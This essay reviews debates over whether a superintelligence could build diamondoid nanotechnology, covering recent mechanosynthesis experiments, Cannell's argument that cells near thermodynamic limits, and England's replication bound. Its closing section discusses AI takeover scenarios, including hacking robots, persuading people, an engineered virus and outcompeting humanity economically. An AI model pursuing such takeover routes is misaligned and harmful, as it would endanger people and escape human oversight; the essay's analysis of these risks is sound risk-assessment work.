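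The list is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim than it looks. He said evolution struggled to find a wheel on a bearing, and a protein that turns as it follows the spiral of DNA is not obviously one. The many variants of ATP synthase also don't show that the first one was easy to evolve. bhauth's stronger point is that cells may have few wheels because they have few uses for them. If so, the rarity of wheels is poor evidence that they are hard to evolve.

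### Mechanosynthesis since 2023

Without enzymes, the remaining route to diamondoid machines is to place atoms mechanically. titotal's 2023 review of this research told of a project that had died. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s, planned to assemble complex structures by machine, and to do so on a large scale, by 2023. Commercial nanofactories were to follow by 2030. Almost all its published work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that carried a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface readily, but when the tool pulled away it took the carbon with it in four simulated attempts out of five. (A later paper, with better simulations, found that the tool worked every time. titotal was sceptical.)

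Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond, starting in 2008, had produced only a few blurred images. The group then moved to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and flipped an atomic switch by mechanical force. Moriarty also said that nobody had yet built even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research.

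Since then, CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, has made progress on the first stage. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally passes a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny current. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a version in which tall molecules stand on the surface and a flat silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule images the chip and can also react with it. The first demonstration removed a hydrogen atom from the chip. Reliable construction still required clean chips, atomic alignment and a way to bring several molecules to the same spot in turn.

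Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) overcame much of this in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Their tool is an adamantane cage with one carbon atom replaced by germanium. It carries two carbon atoms on top, under a protective iodine atom. They first remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to mark the building site, and strip the iodine from the tool. They then switch off the voltage and bring the chip closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the carbon bonds to the silicon. As they pull back, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks and the carbon stays on the silicon.

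This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team drew an X from nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, and joined new pairs to old ones to make chains of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, so all four should succeed about 70 percent of the time. By comparison, a cubic micron of diamond contains roughly 180 billion atoms. The work takes place in a near-perfect vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and each tool delivers only one pair of atoms before it has to be replaced by the next.

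A month later, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that on bare silicon the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom. They replaced the tool's germanium with carbon to strengthen the bond that had been breaking. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 kelvin. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. It could also pick up stray atoms, a first form of error correction.

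These results make titotal's verdict that the field had stalled at its first step out of date, though no one has yet built a diamond lattice this way, let alone a machine. They also bear on bhauth's claim that holding molecules in position cannot replace catalysts. In a later review of an earlier post, bhauth explained that good positioning doesn't remove the energy barrier to a reaction. On this argument, a machine must grip molecules strongly with specialised holders to force them over the barrier, and such holders are effectively enzymes. In the Ottawa experiments, mechanical force does carry the reaction over its barriers. But the holder is indeed specialised, and it works because it carries a radical that would not last in a cell.

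People also disagree about whether a superintelligence could skip the years of laboratory work. A commenter who runs a molecular nanotechnology company told titotal's readers that it could not, because simulations accurate enough to predict these reactions take too long to run, and faster approximations need experimental data to correct them. AI learned to predict protein folding from a public archive of measured structures, but mechanosynthesis had no such archive. Others replied that a superintelligence might find better approximations or extract more from existing data.

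The work on bare silicon partly supports each side. The calculated energies of the two bonds that could break in the original tool differed by only 0.03 electronvolts, about the energy of a single van der Waals contact, so Blue and colleagues had to find out by experiment which would break. But calculated bond energies also suggested swapping germanium for carbon, and that prediction held in every attempt.

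## Cannell's objection that cells are already near the thermodynamic limit

Machines with strong bonds throughout might be tougher than cells, but Jacob Cannell thinks they would have to use just as much energy. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, which he posted on LessWrong in April 2023, he writes that cells copy DNA and rearrange matter with close to the least energy physics allows. He argues that no superintelligence will build nanotechnology that does significantly better "unless/until they can rewrite the laws of physics". Yudkowsky and Soares claimed in 2025 that organisms are nowhere near the limits of energy efficiency.

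The post does not discuss the bonds in proteins, so it attacks Yudkowsky's conclusion by another route.

### Why building something costs energy

Cannell explained his reasoning in an earlier LessWrong discussion about whether evolution reliably finds the best possible design. Imagine a computer memory with two cells. Copying the contents of one cell into the other overwrites whatever the other cell held. Physics does not let the old information simply vanish, so it passes into the surroundings, usually as heat. The least heat this can produce for one bit is the Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer:

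*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Cannell applies the same idea to matter. Loose molecules can be arranged in a great many ways, and a machine that puts them into one structure removes that disorder, much as writing to a memory removes its old contents. The disorder has to reappear somewhere else, so even a perfect assembler would have to give off some heat, whatever its parts were made of.

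Cannell concluded that cells are Pareto optimal, which means that nothing could do better than a cell in one respect without doing worse in another. He contrasted them with an old process for manufacturing computer chips, which is not Pareto optimal because a later process can do nearly all the same things better. If cells were like the old process, someone could build artificial cells that copied themselves much faster with much less energy. He argued that if cells are already optimal, nanotechnology can only be bioengineering.

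### How close cells come to the minimum

Cells power much of their work by splitting ATP. Under the conditions inside a cell, splitting one molecule releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, nearly 30 times the Landauer limit. But that energy may do more than erase one bit, so a fair comparison needs the minimum energy for the particular task.

Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, compared the energy cells use with the thermodynamic minimum for two tasks. A ribosome picks each amino acid from 20 kinds, so the minimum is *kT* ln 20, or about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. It uses four ATP, about 26 times as much. DNA has four letters, so the minimum for copying each letter is *kT* ln 4. Cells use about 12 ATP per letter, or 165 times the minimum, which is hard to reconcile with Cannell's statement that cells copy DNA using near minimal energy.

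A biomedical engineering student raised the nearly 30-fold gap in the earlier discussion. Cannell suspected that the student had confused the limit for unreliable operations with the higher limit for reliable ones. His point is fair, because a step driven by energy *E* is roughly *e*^(*E*/*kT*) times as likely to run forwards as backwards. That ratio is only two to one at the Landauer limit, which is too low for copying a genome, but about a hundred million to one with the energy of one ATP.

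*Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) describes a simulated computer made of reacting molecules that shows the same trade-off between energy and reliability. The computer ran at only about 6.4 times the Landauer limit, with a yield of better than 20 to 1. Cells copy DNA far more accurately than that, but reliability alone doesn't explain why a single letter should take 12 ATP.

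Part of the energy also does chemical work. *Dissipation during the Gating Cycle of the Bacterial Mechanosensitive Ion Channel* points out that the fuel for copying DNA is tied to the step that extends the strand, so researchers can't separate the energy used for the chemistry from the energy used for the information. The paper's experiment avoids this problem by using an *E. coli* membrane channel that opens under tension and needs no chemical fuel. The energy lost by the channel came close to the Landauer limit.

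The ribosome is also only one part of a cell. Cells have to replace damaged proteins, and Kempes and colleagues calculate that this makes the smallest bacteria over ten times less efficient than the largest at producing protein for growth. *Impedance Matching and the Choice Between Alternative Pathways* puts molecular biological systems at 20 to 10,000 times the ideal minimum, though it also calls them the most efficient systems known.

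These figures leave limited room for improvement in protein synthesis. By this calculation, a machine would need at least about a twenty-sixth of the energy cells use to write the same sequences, and a reliable machine would need more. Diamond offers no obvious advantage, since placing its atoms mechanically would probably take more energy per atom than building a protein.

### England's estimate for a whole bacterium

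Cannell also quoted a result about whole cells, which another participant in the discussion had found. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England estimated the least heat a bacterium must give off when it divides. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, starts from the fact that a process is hard to reverse only if it increases the total entropy, or disorder, of the system and its surroundings:

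*Q*/*kT* + Δ*S* ≥ ln(*P*forward/*P*reverse)

*Q* is the heat released, Δ*S* is the change in entropy of the bacterium and its food, and the two probabilities are of one cell becoming two and of two becoming one. The less likely the reversal, the more heat the cell must release.

Nobody has observed a bacterium turning back into its food, so England instead estimated the chance of a more likely event, that all the peptide bonds in an *E. coli* cell break within one 20-minute division. The cell contains about 1.6 billion of these bonds, which link amino acids, and each would take about 600 years to break by itself in water. From that chance, he calculated that division must release at least about 42 *kT* of heat per bond. In experiments, fast-growing *E. coli* release 220 *kT* per bond, less than six times that minimum.

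The estimate is rough. The 2012 preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used a simpler model of how a cell falls apart and found that *E. coli* gave off less than three times the minimum heat. England also thought both versions overestimated the chance of reversal. If so, the true minimum is higher and *E. coli* is closer to it, which would support Cannell's objection.

However, the bound applies only to a replicator with the size, composition, growth rate and durability of *E. coli*. Most of the minimum heat comes from durability and growth rate, since England estimated that arranging the parts in order takes no more than 10 *kT* per bond. Writing information, which Cannell's argument is about, therefore accounts for only a small part of the heat.

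England's bound requires more durable structures to give off more heat when they copy themselves. For a simple molecule that copies itself in an hour, he calculated a minimum of about 29 kJ/mol if it is made of RNA, whose links last around four years in water. The minimum rises to 67 kJ/mol for DNA, whose links last some 30 million years. By this reasoning, a machine with strong bonds would have to give off more heat than a fragile one that grew at the same rate, though a link that lasts millions of times longer only about doubles the minimum.

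More awkwardly for Cannell, England wrote that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to "grow dramatically faster than it does currently" while producing the same heat. He expected the slowest reactions to limit its growth instead. In MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow*, he added that bacteria have many tasks besides division and are unlikely to have evolved the fastest possible growth. But if a machine could copy itself much faster than a cell using the same energy, with no other disadvantage, the cell would not be Pareto optimal.

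Later papers have questioned the bound itself. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) argues that a true reversal would have to undo replication event by event, and that a cell's death can't stand in for that reversal, even to get a rough lower bound. It also notes that a living cell gives off heat whether or not it divides.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, makes a more fundamental objection to England's general formula, which assumes that each replicator has a fixed chance of copying itself and a fixed chance of decaying back into its ingredients. When Kolchinsky extended the formula to a population of *n* replicators, the minimum entropy per copy grew with ln *n*, so it would increase without limit as the population grew, which is impossible. Real replicators usually decay into waste by another route,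 and thermodynamics then sets no universal relation between their growth and decay rates. Kolchinsky accepts the underlying inequality between irreversibility and entropy, but the "less than six times" figure does not measure a cell's distance from a universal limit.

Heat is also an incomplete measure of what a cell wastes. Cossetto, Rodenfels and Sartori (2025), in *Charting dissipation across the microbial world*, analysed 504 records of microbial growth. Microbes that use oxygen, as *E. coli* did in England's example, lose energy almost entirely as heat. Many that live without oxygen create as much entropy through the chemicals they release. Some that turn acetate into methane absorb heat as they grow, so a comparison based on heat alone would make them look more than 100% efficient.

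### Efficient at what?

Cannell's claim covers only what cells evolved to do. In the earlier discussion, he called human uses of biology irrelevant to it. But an AI or a biotechnology company would have its own uses in mind. The biomedical engineering student argued that either could design cells or machines many orders of magnitude better at a chosen task, even if natural cells copied themselves perfectly. Freitas's artificial red blood cell, for example, is meant to carry oxygen and would not need to copy itself.

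The student also doubted that a few efficient parts could show that whole cells are optimal, because researchers may be more likely to publish striking cases of efficiency than dull cases of waste. Cannell thought publication bias would favor inefficiency instead, since finding it in an important process would be surprising. He mentioned papers on the inefficiency of a key enzyme in photosynthesis. He also pointed out that some supposed design flaws have proved to be good designs on closer study, including the backward-facing retina that Yudkowsky listed among evolution's mistakes in 2008.

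Another participant brought up poplar trees that a company had engineered to grow faster, using genes from pumpkins and green algae. If the extra growth has no disadvantages for the trees, natural poplars were not optimal.

Energy use is only one measure of performance, even at the same task. The LessWrong user Vaniver observed that a bird may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet flies faster and carries passengers. Yudkowsky claimed this kind of advantage in 2021, when he said nanosystems would have much more power per unit of volume.

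An artificial motor could deliver far more power for its volume than ATP synthase, the rotary machine that makes ATP. ATP synthase is roughly 10 nanometres wide and 20 tall, and if it makes 300 molecules a second, it delivers about 10⁷ watts per cubic metre. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated that an electrostatic motor tens of nanometres across could deliver more than 10¹⁵, a hundred million times as much, though nobody has built one. Because ATP synthase is already close to perfectly efficient, as Yudkowsky accepts, the motor's advantage would come almost entirely from speed.

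A whole machine could not use all of that power for long. A cubic micron packed with Drexler's motors would produce about a milliwatt, but full sunlight delivers only about a nanowatt to a square micron, so energy supply would limit a solar-powered replicator long before the number of motors did. Still, a nanowatt is about 800 times the heat output of a dividing *E. coli*, by England's figures. Thermodynamic efficiency therefore leaves plenty of room for machines that work faster than cells, provided they can collect the energy and get rid of the heat.

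### Reversible computing and the brain

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid most erasure. A reversible computer swaps the contents of its memory cells instead of overwriting them, so it can always run backwards. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), such a machine could in theory lose almost no energy, though practical limitations cause significant losses. One LessWrong commenter estimated that reversible computing could save 15 orders of magnitude and thought this would make many designs for synthetic life more feasible, but conceded that no suitable material exists yet.

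Cannell replied that reversible circuits become very large because they have to keep every unwanted intermediate result. An assembler would face the same problem, since it would have to store as much useless information as it wrote into the things it built. He also noted that engineers disagree about whether reversible computers are practical, and that very few people work on them. His reply is convincing for construction, because disordered raw materials have to lose their disorder somehow. It is weaker for a computer inside a nanomachine, where the obstacles are engineering problems.

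Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree most sharply about the brain. In a 2021 passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Yudkowsky says the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out before they can fire again. Kempes and colleagues cite estimates that synapses, the connections between neurons, use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore reasonable if erasing a bit is the right comparison. Cannell thinks it is the wrong one, because a synapse performs an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and sending signals between neurons takes additional energy. The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil disputed Cannell's conclusion in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

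The dispute about the brain has little bearing on proteins. Yudkowsky contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, which evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to improve. He and Cannell largely agree about the cell's oldest machinery.

### What this means for AI risk

Cannell is arguing against a scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, becomes vastly more capable on much the same hardware, and builds nanotechnology that gives it still more computing power and kills everyone. He argues that this cannot happen quickly if neither brains nor cells leave much room for improvement. He still doesn't think AI is safe. He expects machines to become much smarter than people, mainly because they will use more power to run faster, and thinks that if AI causes extinction, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting humanity in the economy. He also accepts that an AI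 could kill many people with an engineered virus, but expects that it would be hard to wipe out humanity that way.

Oliver Habryka argued in a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that efficiency hardly matters, because a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". Cannell asked for his calculations and offered some of his own. A one-gigawatt power station could run about a million graphics processors, the chips used for AI, but Nvidia was then making fewer than 100,000 of its best ones a year. The data centre would cost over 100 billion dollars, and Cannell doubted that the resulting AI could disempower humanity. But he thought the same power station could eventually support 100 million artificial minds as efficient as a human brain.

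Habryka took this as support for his own view, since it made chip production, not energy, the bottleneck. Cannell agreed that energy was not an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI, but maintained that it would be one for superintelligence. Habryka's argument is stronger. Companies can build more chip factories and power stations, and 100 million minds working together could be dangerous without being more efficient than people. Cannell's numbers better support the claim that the process would take time.

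Other commenters pointed out that an AI could take over without nanotechnology. It might wait until robots were common in homes and factories and then hack them, or it might gain power by persuading people. On this view, nanotechnology matters mainly because it could let an AI do without human industry sooner.

The speed of such a takeover affects what people can do about it. Governments may have time to see the danger and change the law if an AI needs years to build robots and factories, but any protection has to be in place beforehand if it can grow its own industry within weeks.
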